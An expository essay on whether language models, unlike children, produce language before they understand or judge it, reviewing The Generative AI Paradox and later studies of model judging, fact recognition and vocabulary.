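# Comprehension before production in children, and whether language models reverse the order

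## What understanding, producing and judging mean, and how each is tested

Children usually understand words before they say them. A child of thirteen months may understand fifty words and say only a handful. Psychologists call understanding words comprehension and saying them production. Macmillan's *Language Development*, a textbook chapter, says that comprehension comes months or even years before production. Even as adults, most people understand many words that they never use.

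*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposes that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may have the opposite order from children. It argues that models write text of expert quality but make mistakes about such text that few people would make. Other researchers have found something like the human order in models, or have traced the apparent difference to the tests. The people in this dispute use "understand" to mean several different things, so the definitions are especially important.

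### The child's dog and the capital of France

Comprehension is getting the intended meaning from what someone else says or writes. For example, a parent asks "Where's the dog?" and the child looks at the dog rather than the cat beside it. Production is putting a meaning into words, or writing an answer, without seeing any options first. The child sees the dog and says "dog". Judging is saying whether a text, answer or argument is correct or appropriate. An adult points at a cow and says "That's a dog", and the child says whether this is right.

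The same child can do well at one of these and badly at another. Toddlers often overextend words, for example by calling cows and cats "dog". Researchers have long disagreed about how far they also do this in comprehension, but Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020) highlight the persistent finding that children often overextend a word in speech even when they understand it correctly on hearing it. In *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, one of the studies behind that finding, Naigles and Gelman (1995) tested 99 toddlers on dogs, cats and cows by watching where they looked. So a child who calls a cow "dog" doesn't necessarily think that cows are dogs, and may just be unable to come up with a better word.

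For models, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the capital of France as an example. "What is the capital of France?" tests production, and a model that answers "London" fails. "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests judgment, and a model can fail by rejecting Paris or, when asked about London instead, by accepting it. Comprehension is narrower than either, and testing it alone takes a contrived example. One could give the model a short story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, then ask which city is the capital in the story. "Lyon" would be a sign that the model had understood the passage, while "Paris" would suggest that it had relied on what it already knew.

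Judging therefore requires more than comprehension. To answer "Is London the capital of France?" a model must understand the question, know the fact and report it. What else judging requires depends on the subject. Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts, where giving a verdict resembles recognising a name on a list; computations, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one; and matters of taste, where a reader can see that Shakespeare is good without being able to write like him. A wrong verdict does not prove misunderstanding, although work on models often treats it as proof. *The Generative AI Paradox*, for example, uses "understanding" to cover both choosing the right answer from a set of candidates and answering questions about the content and appropriateness of a text.

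### Three senses of "comes first"

The claim that comprehension comes first may mean that it appears earlier in time. Benedict (1979), in *Early lexical development*, compared the first fifty words that eight infants each understood with the first fifty they each said. Comprehension began at around nine months and reached fifty words at about thirteen months. Production began at around twelve months and reached fifty words at about eighteen months.

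It may also mean that comprehension is better than production at a given moment, which a single measurement can test. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension* reports vocabulary checklist results for 77 infants. At fifteen months, they understood about 51% of the words and said about 6%. At eighteen months, they understood 61% and said 17%.

The strongest meaning is that production requires comprehension, so nobody can say correctly what they don't understand. Averages cannot settle this claim, but a clear exception can refute it. In *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*, Stromswold and Lichtenstein describe two children who had essentially no speech but no difficulty understanding it. One came from the linguist Eric Lenneberg's work, and they tested the other themselves.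 These cases show that understanding does not require speaking. An exception to the claim that speaking requires understanding would be a child who says something correctly but misunderstands it. *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* (2020) reports a search for such children among Dutch two- and three-year-olds.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Most people learn to read before they learn to drive, but that doesn't show that driving requires literacy. An early lead in understanding can also disappear, as it has for adults who both understand and say "dog" without effort. A lead at one moment can also come from forgetting. Someone who spoke fluent German twenty years ago may still follow a conversation but no longer be able to join it. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm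 a fact before they could state it. The gap mostly closed with more training but reopened when the models later learned unrelated things, so a single test at the end would have missed most of these changes.

Researchers can follow children as they learn, whereas most tests of language models compare a finished model's scores. *The Generative AI Paradox* moves between claims about order, dependence and relative skill. It says that in humans, understanding "almost always precedes" expert production, and a page later calls understanding a "prerequisite" for it. In models, it says, production is "not contingent upon" understanding and can therefore "exceed" it. Its experiments compare finished models with people, which gives direct evidence about which does better at each task when tested, weak evidence about dependence, and no evidence about the order in which a model acquired its abilities.

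### How researchers test children

Researchers can record what a child says, but they cannot directly observe what the child understands. Pinto and Zuckerman (2018) point out in *Coloring Book* that asking the child to explain does not solve this problem, because explaining requires production. Every test of comprehension therefore has to infer understanding from how the child performs some task.

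People tend to look at a thing as they hear its name, and *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures* describes how researchers turned this tendency into a test of whether infants understand words. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, tested 33 infants, each sitting on a parent's lap in front of two pictures, such as a banana and some hair. The parent heard a sentence over headphones and repeated it aloud while an eye tracker followed the infant's gaze. Because an infant may look at the banana just because she likes bananas, the researchers compared how much she looked at it when the parent named it with how much she looked at it when the parent named the hair. The difference was positive for 26 of the 33 infants. It averaged only about seven percentage points, which is enough to show that the group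 knew something about some of the words, but not which infants knew which words. An infant's failure to look at the named picture is even harder to interpret, because she may know the word but prefer the other picture, as Junge, Boumeester and colleagues (2021) warn in *Development of the N400 for Word Learning*. Some laboratories record brain responses instead, which doesn't require the infant to do anything.

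Parents' checklists are much cheaper. The most widely used, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, list several hundred words, and the parent marks those that the child "understands" or "says". Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2016), who built *Wordbank*, a public database of the results, count adaptations for more than sixty languages. They also concede that some parents overestimate their children and others underestimate them, and that reports of comprehension in the youngest are probably biased in several ways. Bergelson and Swingley had the parents of the infants in their study fill in such a checklist. The most common answer was that the child knew none of its 395 words, although their other test had found some comprehension in the same infants at the same age.

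Older children can do more demanding tasks. In picture choice, the child hears a sentence such as "The zebra is being scratched by the monkey" and points to one of two or three pictures. In acting out, she performs the sentence with toys. In a truth-value judgment, she sees one picture and says whether the sentence fits it, which is judging in the sense above. Pinto and Zuckerman criticize all three. Acting out is close to ordinary play, but a shy or inventive child may do anything with the toys, and the experimenter then has to interpret it. The other two tasks are easier to score but less natural. Picture choice requires children to compare interpretations, which takes effort and is not something they normally do. In truth-value judgments, some children tend to say yes whether or not the sentence fits the picture.

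Pinto and Zuckerman had children colour in a drawing to match a sentence, so the children never saw the competing interpretations as separate pictures. Dutch-speaking children scored higher on grammar with this method than with picture choice. Immigrant children who had only recently been exposed to Dutch scored lower on vocabulary with colouring than with picture choice, and the researchers argue that the lower scores were more accurate. If they are right, picture choice can underestimate or overestimate what children know, so its results can't be corrected by assuming that children always know more than they show.

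Researchers test production by recording everyday talk or by eliciting speech. Recordings capture what a child says unprompted, but transcribing them is slow, and Frank and colleagues note that the vocabulary they yield varies with the length of the session, the setting and the other speaker. A word may be missing from an hour of tape because the child had no occasion to use it. Researchers can create the occasion by eliciting speech. In *Acquisition of non-canonical word orders in Mandarin Chinese*, an experimenter names the characters in two pictures and describes what happens in the left one, and the child then describes the right one. Hearing the experimenter's sentence probably helps the child somewhat, because she can model her own on it.

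Comparing comprehension with production therefore means comparing two tasks, and one task may be harder than the other. Researchers use the term "task demands" for difficulties that come from the test rather than the ability being tested. According to *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, looking tests have the lowest task demands and have worked for sentence comprehension in children from about seventeen months old. Picture-choice tests have higher demands, and acting-out tests have the highest.

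### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text and adjust the numbers so that it predicts the next token better. *RLP* (2025) calls next-token prediction the standard objective and adds that a model picks up grammar and meaning along the way. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says, "A base model does not answer you." Given "What is the capital of France?", it may write "Paris" or continue with a second quiz question.

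Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the objective is still next-token prediction, only on different text. Next, developers use people's preferences between rival answers to push the model towards the kind people like. They also give it mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for correct ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers have recently made large gains with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

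### How researchers test models

For language models, the counterpart to picture choice is the multiple-choice question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* why this differs from answering freely. An open question requires the model to produce one of the correct answers. With options, it only has to tell one correct answer from a few wrong ones, and sometimes it can do that without seeing the question. The difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options, since "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

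Researchers can also question a model about a text, either someone else's or its own. *The Generative AI Paradox* compares questioning a model about its own text to an oral examination. Researchers can also show a model a question with one proposed answer and ask it to judge the answer. Using these judgments in place of a human grader's is called model as judge. Chandak and colleagues distinguish this from matching, in which the grader also receives the correct answer and only has to decide whether the two mean the same. Matching is fairly close to pure comprehension, whereas a judge without the correct answer has to know or work out the solution. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek v3's agreement with the true grades was 0.98 as a matcher and 0.72 as a judge, where 1 is perfect agreement.

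All these tests rely on text that the model writes, so even asking it for a judgment partly tests production. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the probabilities that the model assigns to words or sentences, much as eye tracking lets them test infants without asking them to point. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) give the example of comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can also compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The alternative is to ask the model which sentence is better English. In the six models that Hu and Levy tested, all now old, the two methods often gave different results, and measuring probabilities generally worked as well as asking questions or better. A wrong answer may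 therefore mean that the model cannot report a distinction that its probabilities reflect. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares the same two methods on word prediction and grammar.

But the model also uses these probabilities to write, so it is unclear whether a preference for "are" counts as comprehension, production, or something that underlies both. Outsiders cannot always see the probabilities, either. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI gave no access to the token probabilities of its chat models.

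The question is whether three claims hold. The first is that humans understand before they produce. The second is that language models produce before they understand, or before they can judge. The third is that, because of this difference, good answers from a model are a weaker reason to trust its judgments than good answers from a person would be. The third claim depends on the first two using "before" in the same sense, because otherwise they don't establish a difference between humans and models.

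## The case that language models reverse the human order

*The Generative AI Paradox* was the first paper to argue in full that language models produce before they understand. It tried to explain why models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, could write like experts yet make simple mistakes. If a person did this, we would suspect that somebody else had done the writing. The paper proposes that models "acquire generation abilities more effectively than understanding", whereas people usually find generation (the paper's word for production) harder.

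### A formula that compares models with people

The researchers express the claim as a formula about a single task, t, such as summarising a news article:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is a score for generating, u is a score for understanding, and the arrow means "implies". If a person and a model are equally good at generating, the person should be better at understanding by more than some margin, ε. Suppose a person and a model each write acceptable summaries of 90 articles out of 100. They see each article with four candidate summaries, and the person picks the right one 95 times and the model 80 times. The gap is 15 points, so the claim holds for any margin below 15. The researchers say only that the margin should be "reasonably large", so the claim has no fixed threshold for success or failure.

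The formula compares a model with a person, not the model's writing with its own understanding, so a model can satisfy it without reversing the human order. Suppose instead that the model picks the right summary 92 times and the person 99 times. The model is then slightly better at choosing than at writing, as the person is, but the formula still holds for a margin of five points.

People and models rarely write equally well, so the researchers also count cases in which the model writes better than people but understands worse. They reason that people who could write as well as the model would understand even more than the people they tested.

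The argument also rests on the premise that people who produce expert work nearly always understand it. The researchers support this with three works on how people become experts. *The Development of Expertise* (Alexander, 2003), for example, presents a theory that grew out of studies of students learning subjects such as history, physics and biology. None of the three is research on child language. A physicist who writes a good paper can surely follow one, but that is no evidence about whether a two-year-old who says a sentence correctly always understands it. The premise doesn't fit the experiments very well either, because the people in them were paid online workers answering mostly everyday questions.

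### Writing an answer and choosing one

In one of their two tests, which they call selective evaluation, the researchers gave models the same task as an open question and as multiple choice. In one example, Austin has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink, and the model must say why. When GPT-4 could write freely, it explained that Austin probably wanted to relax after a bad day. When it had to choose between "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it chose "Go to the bar", which is what Austin did rather than why he did it.

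The researchers took their questions from 13 existing datasets, which cover common sense, dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising and judging whether one statement supports another. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between July and September 2023, with 500 questions per task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, decided whether the written answers were acceptable. The workers also did the choosing tasks themselves to provide the human scores.

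On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on 7. The workers also compared the models' answers with human ones side by side and often preferred GPT-4's because they were longer, more elegant and more informative.

However, the human score for writing is the share of the datasets' reference answers that the workers accepted, so nobody wrote answers specifically for this comparison. The reference answer about Austin is "Settle down", which works as a multiple-choice option, but few people would say it if a friend asked why Austin went to the bar. GPT-4's explanation is a better reply than the reference answer, but that is weak evidence that GPT-4 explains things better than a person who is trying to.

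The human score for choosing is probably too high. The researchers used a qualifying round to pick 130 careful workers, then had three of them answer each question and took the majority answer, which will usually be more accurate than one ordinary reader's.

The models may also have been at a disadvantage when choosing between options. The researchers ran them at a temperature of 1, which means a model picks its words at random in proportion to their probabilities. A model that gives the right option a probability of 70% will choose a wrong one three times in ten. Randomness does less harm to a written answer, because there are many acceptable ways to say that Austin wanted to relax.

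### When the wrong options are subtle

Most of the datasets came with wrong options, but the researchers had to make them for XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on a given piece of information.

The easy wrong options were the right answers to other questions. In one conversation, a speaker who is afraid of sharks asks whether there are waves outside the ocean. The right reply mentions lakes and rivers, while one of the wrong replies is a question about who first climbed "it", presumably a mountain.

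To create subtly wrong answers, the researchers replaced up to two names or similar details in the source text with others from the same text, then had GPT-4 write an answer based on the altered version. If an article reported that Anna sued Ben, the altered article might report that Ben sued Anna. A summary of the altered article would be fluent and on topic but wrong about who sued whom.

GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time when the options were easy, but its score fell to 19% when they were subtle, while people still scored high. The drop was much smaller for the conversations. Models made the most mistakes when the material was long.

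GPT-4's score of 19% is hard to interpret because it is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who guessed on all 500 questions would score 19% or less about once in a thousand attempts. GPT-4 was therefore probably not guessing, and something led it to choose the wrong summaries.

GPT-4 may have preferred the wrong answers in the 19% test because it had written all three of them, while a journalist had written the right one. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4 compare its own summaries with those by humans and other models, partly on XSUM articles. It tended to prefer its own, most strongly when the alternative was by a human. When the researchers labelled the XSUM summaries by source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 switched its preference to the summary labelled as its own. But they did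 not plant errors in the summaries, so their result makes a bias plausible in the 19% test without showing how large it was.

The right answers were also imperfect. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that XSUM's summaries are the sentences journalists used to introduce their articles, and that they often contain true information missing from the article. For one article about the London mayoral election, the journalist's sentence gives the year as 2016, which the article never mentions. A reader who checks every detail against the article could therefore reject the right answer.

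People saw the same imperfect answers and still chose well. They may have been more forgiving about details such as a date, or noticed that one option differed in style from the other three. Either way, GPT-4 made mistakes that people avoided, which gives some support to the researchers' claim. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 failed to understand the article or preferred its own prose.

### Bob's sketches

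In the other test, interrogative evaluation, a model writes a text and then answers questions about it. The researchers ran this test at large scale on three datasets. For XSUM, they gave the model a one-sentence summary, had it write a matching article, and then asked which of four summaries fitted the article best. They kept only the texts that workers had judged correct. Workers then answered the same questions about these texts and consistently did better than the models.

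The formula requires a comparison with people answering questions about their own writing. The researchers did not collect this data, because doing so would have been complicated, and assumed that people would be nearly perfect. They argue that the workers beat the models on texts the models had written, so people should do even better on their own. This is reasonable, since people who have just written a story usually know what they meant by it. The XSUM part has a more serious weakness. It reused the options from the choosing test, so any preference GPT-4 had for its own summaries would affect these results too.

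The researchers also questioned GPT-4 by hand about three of its stories. They asked for two paragraphs about three people building a house, and GPT-4 wrote about Bob, an architect, Allen, a handyman, and Chris, a carpenter. The friends decide to build their dream house after "years of saving money and sketching designs". Bob sketches a two-storey country house with a wooden porch. He and Chris put up the frame, walls and roof, and Allen does the plumbing and wiring. During breaks they sit on the bare frame and look out over the hills.

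The researchers asked GPT-4 how many times Bob sketched the house, and it answered that the story mentions one sketch. They count this as an error because, in their reading, Bob had been sketching designs for years. But the story doesn't say which of the friends drew the earlier designs, or that the designs were of this house, so GPT-4's answer is defensible. In another version, the researchers asked how many designs the friends had sketched in total. GPT-4 again found only one, which was clearly wrong.

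When asked whether the very first sketch showed two storeys, GPT-4 wrongly answered yes. Only Bob's later sketch has two storeys, and the story gives no details of the earlier ones.

When asked whether the plumbing went in before or after the walls and roof, GPT-4 said that the story suggested after. The researchers object that plumbing usually goes in before the walls, since it runs inside them. The story mentions the walls and roof first but does not give an order. In a timber house, builders often run the pipes after the frame and roof are up but before they close the walls, so neither answer is quite right. Answering the question also depends more on knowledge of building than on the story.

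When asked what the friends probably did in their last break before they finished the house, GPT-4 answered that they sat on the bare frame again, looking at the hills. A person who pictured the scene would probably have noticed that hardly any of the frame would still be bare by then.

GPT-4 therefore clearly failed two of these four questions, and the other two are debatable. The researchers say they looked for simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so the examples are evidence that such mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

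GPT-4's contradictions are better evidence because they are mistakes whatever the right answer is. About a story in which three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities, GPT-4 wrote that a reader would expect them to report it, and then that their decision to report it was the most surprising part. About a story involving a spaceship, it wrote that three scientists had studied blueprints before they decided to build the ship, and then that they had studied the blueprints because they were planning to build it. A person who had written either story would be unlikely to give both answers.

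### Pictures and precise instructions

The researchers made the same argument about images, but used one system to produce them and others to judge them. Midjourney, an image generator, drew pictures from captions. The researchers then used CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture matches a text, to choose which of two pictures fitted a caption, and compared those choices with people's.

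| Set of captions | Midjourney drew a fitting picture | Best system chose the right picture | People chose the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 85% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 88% | 97% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 85% | 100% |

The choosing systems scored higher than Midjourney on every set. Part of their lead comes from luck, because guessing between two pictures is right 50% of the time, but the results are still hardly evidence that production is ahead of judging. They do fit the formula, and *The Generative AI Paradox* counts them as support, because people chose better than the systems and, the researchers assume, could not draw as well as Midjourney.

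Using separate systems to test generation and understanding is also a problem. If Midjourney draws a mountain goat and another system fails to recognise it as a goat, neither has produced something that it fails to understand. The researchers reply that their hypothesis was never limited to a single model. The published version of their formula has separate symbols for the model that generates and the model that understands, where the first version had one symbol for both. They add that image generators are worse at understanding than systems built for it, so using separate systems gave the machines their best chance. That is a fair defence of a claim about the technology as a whole, but it doesn't help settle whether a good answer from a model is a reason to trust the same model's judgment.

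The researchers report an exception from their language experiments in an appendix. They gave GPT-4 thirteen kinds of precise writing instructions, such as to write a ten-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh is "beach" and the tenth is "math". They then asked GPT-4 whether its own text met the instructions. It often did better at checking than at writing. The researchers suggest that exact rules are easy to check but hard to follow when writing, which is surely true of people as well.

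So whether a given model is better at producing or at judging can depend on the kind of task. Davidson and colleagues, whose models could confirm facts before they could state them, likewise think the paradox involves a different kind of task from the one they studied and may have different causes.

### Whether writing and choosing go together

The researchers also make an argument that does not depend on models having low scores. They compared each task's score for writing with its score for choosing. For people, tasks with higher writing scores also tended to have higher choosing scores, but this link was weaker for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If writing depends on understanding, the two scores should rise and fall together, so a weak link would suggest that models write without relying much on the understanding they need for choosing.

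This is the paper's most direct evidence about dependence, but the human link may partly come from the scoring. If a dataset has many poor reference answers, workers reject them when marking, which lowers the human score for writing. Workers also fail to pick these answers out of a list, which lowers the human score for choosing. The two human scores then fall together, even though different people wrote the answers and chose between them. GPT-4's scores don't have this connection, because the workers marked GPT-4's own writing, while its choosing score still depended on the reference answers. This difference alone would lead us to expect a weaker link in GPT-4.

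There were also at most 13 tasks, and the plot used the subtle options wherever the researchers made them. A single extreme point, such as GPT-4's 19% on summaries, can change the slope considerably. A better experiment would have the same people write answers and choose between them, and would check whether those who wrote well also chose well.

The researchers also anticipated the objection that the models may have seen the datasets during training. They reply that this should have helped with both writing and choosing, and that the models cannot have seen the texts in the questioning test during training because the models had only just written them. The second point is convincing, but the first is less certain, since a memorised reference answer might be easier for a model to recognise than to reproduce, or the reverse.

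The researchers suggest that the reversal occurs because training rewards a model directly for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. They did not test this hypothesis.

They also expected smaller and weaker models to show a larger gap, and GPT-3.5 often did show a larger gap than GPT-4. If they are right, the gap may shrink as models improve. Both models date from 2023, and researchers have since made similar comparisons with reasoning models.

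### Marking trivia answers

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) tests whether a model that can answer a question can also mark other models' answers to it. The researchers gave 905 trivia questions with known answers to four models in December 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13b, a small open model. They marked every answer by hand.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then acted as judges. Each wrote its own marking guide and labelled answers "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know", without seeing the known answers. When a judge chose "partially correct", the researchers prompted it to choose either "correct" or "incorrect". They excluded answers labelled "I don't know" and any that remained undecided, then counted how often the judge's labels matched the researchers' own.

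| Model | Own answers correct | Right about GPT-3.5's answers | Right about GPT-4's answers | Right about PaLM-2's answers | Right about Vicuna's answers | Average as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 78% | 77% | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | – | 87% | 64% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% | 79% | – | 52% | 70% |
| Vicuna-13b | 46% | – | – | – | – | – |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 17 and 8 points lower at judging than at answering, while PaLM-2 scored 4 points higher at judging.

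As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, the shortfall came largely from Vicuna's answers. Without them, GPT-4 averages 87.5% as a judge, against 88% for its own answers, and GPT-3.5 averages 77.5%, against 79%. These gaps are too small to be strong evidence of a paradox.

Vicuna also gave strange answers, often responding to a question with a list of options and then writing more quiz questions. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor for The Philadelphia Story, it listed Cary Grant, James Stewart (the correct answer), Spencer Tracy and Clark Gable, then repeated the question. GPT-4 marked this as incorrect. When Vicuna gave a similar list for the director of Stagecoach, with the right name in it, GPT-4 chose "I don't know". Since GPT-4 had answered both questions correctly itself, the inconsistency in its marking was about what counts as an answer.

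PaLM-2 is a weaker exception than it looks. A judge that called every answer correct would have scored 79% on GPT-3.5's answers, 88% on GPT-4's and 46% on Vicuna's, an average of 71%. PaLM-2 averaged 70%, and the more detailed counts suggest that it was behaving much like such a judge. On questions that PaLM-2 had answered correctly itself, it caught only 51 of 313 wrong answers (16%), while GPT-4 caught 460 of 578 (80%). GPT-4's more common mistake was to reject right answers, which it did 356 times. The average scores don't show this difference, which would matter a lot to anyone choosing a judge.

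The better evidence for a gap comes from these same questions, which the judge had itself answered correctly. Oh and colleagues expected the judges to mark every answer to them correctly, since the judges apparently had the knowledge needed. They report that the judges were right 80 to 90% of the time, but their published counts, pooled over the models whose answers were being marked, give between 77% and 79%. The judges even rejected, or declined to fully accept, some of their own correct answers. GPT-4 did this with about 8% of them, GPT-3.5 with 18% and PaLM-2 with 4%.

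So being able to answer a question did not guarantee judging someone else's answer to it correctly. The experiment cannot show whether models differ from people in this respect, because no people acted as judges. A person who knows that James Stewart won the Oscar might also hesitate over a list of four actors. Few teachers would claim to reach the 100 per cent expected of a perfectly consistent judge when marking 905 trivia answers. Oh and colleagues also caution that they studied a single task, with fairly clear-cut answers.

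They also found the opposite mismatch. When GPT-4 had got a question wrong and another model had got it right, GPT-4 accepted the right answer in 35 of 45 cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 118 of 161 and PaLM-2 in 296 of 332. The researchers treat this as a further paradox because the models approved answers that differed from their own. PaLM-2's result may only reflect a tendency to say "correct". But GPT-4 was a fairly strict judge, and its 35 acceptances look more like the comprehension-first order it is supposed to reverse, as when someone cannot think of a name but recognises it on hearing it.

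## The case that models, too, recognise before they can produce

GPT-4 sometimes accepted a correct trivia answer that it had failed to produce. Davidson and colleagues tested models repeatedly during training and found that recognition came before production. Other researchers have found that fully trained models recognise many words and facts that they fail to produce. Results for language use, logic and mathematics are more mixed.

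### A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari

Outsiders rarely know how often a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore had other language models invent 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and write ten sentences expressing each one. They trained eight models on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

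After every pass through the sentences, called an epoch, the researchers tested production by asking "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" They tested judging by asking whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether a wrong candidate was. The models never saw such questions in training. Because models tend to answer yes, the researchers also asked whether each answer was incorrect. Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones counted equally, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%.

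All eight models improved at judging the facts before they improved at stating them. At one stage, they could judge the facts well above chance but state almost none of them. Production then caught up, sooner in the larger models, though Phi-4 Mini still had a gap when training ended.

This is the best evidence that models can share the child's order, because it shows which ability comes first during training rather than comparing two scores from a finished model. If a model judges facts better than chance while producing almost none of them, it has learned to recognise them first, however the two tests are scaled.

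But the models first learned to judge a fact, which is different from understanding language. They could already read English, and presumably understood the question about Hoibalbali before they knew the answer. Accepting the right name may require only associating it with the disease, while stating it means writing the whole name, piece by piece, without being shown it. The models were also trained on the invented facts only after their ordinary training, and in short, clear sentences. Davidson and colleagues leave open whether the same order holds when a model first learns from raw text.

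### When the model learns something else

In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Larger models kept more of their ability to judge, as did models trained for longer on the invented facts.

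In the third phase, the researchers took a model that had learned about Hoibalbali, replaced the old cure with a new one in every training sentence, and continued training. The model began to give the new cure and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge, it accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the training data had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong.

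Accepting both answers is not always a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures. But where only one answer can be right, the third phase gives some support to the view that models reverse the order. The model produces the right answer but also accepts the wrong one, so its production is ahead of its judging.

The researchers looked for the same problem in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart of popular songs with one song in each place. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that held the same place in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Gemini had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, which looks more like confusion about dates than an old answer surviving an update. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks, which fits the researchers' explanation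 better.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training data of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, so they chose three kinds of fact that probably appear in it with very different frequency. The press widely reports the closing value of the S&P 500 share index. Scores from the NBA, the American basketball league, get less coverage, and few people write about winning lottery numbers after the draw. The facts ran from 2002 to 2024, a period when the web grew enormously. To make false versions, the researchers changed the share index by up to 2%, scores by up to ten points and two of the five lottery numbers by up to twenty.

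The models could neither produce nor judge the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could judge facts that they could not produce, and with the most they could do both. They reached this last stage for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. The invented facts showed the same order, although for these real facts the researchers inferred exposure from the subject and the year.

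They illustrate the middle stage with Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game. Alice is right. For games from around that time, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted right scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own score, it will support only Alice in about 70% of such disputes (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob in 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%. The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent, but it suggests that showing the model each score is more useful than asking it for the score.

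Across all three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the facts and judged 73% correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% and judged 83% correctly. But guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, and correcting for that removes nearly all of the gap between producing and judging. Some models also refused to produce answers, especially lottery numbers, but none refused to judge. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model tested, produced no correct answers, partly because it often refused. The results from the commercial models therefore support the case much less than those from the invented facts do.

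### On the tip of the tongue

Other evidence comes from facts and words that a trained model seems to have learned but cannot recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But when the best models could not reason first, they failed at least one of four ordinary questions for 26 to 34% of these facts.

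If an article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, models answer more reliably when asked where Oasis first played than when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it could reliably answer questions about 83% in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. When the researchers offered four options, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Guessing can't explain the lack of a gap, since it helps equally in both directions, but high multiple-choice scores may leave little room for a difference.

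Calderon and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not reliably state. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning barely improved production, but they only raised it from low to medium, and the low setting may already be enough for recalling a single fact.

The closest parallel to a child's vocabulary comes from *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave six open models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked for each word 21 times. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times when given a definition describing the belief that a country should manage its international relations without input from others. But it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options, whatever their order, and when told that the word began with "u", it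 gave that word in 20 attempts out of 20.

The models failed to produce 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones, but then recognised most of the words they had missed. Recognising a word among four options is weak evidence that a model knows it, because the model can work out which option fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement in 28 to 41% of cases.

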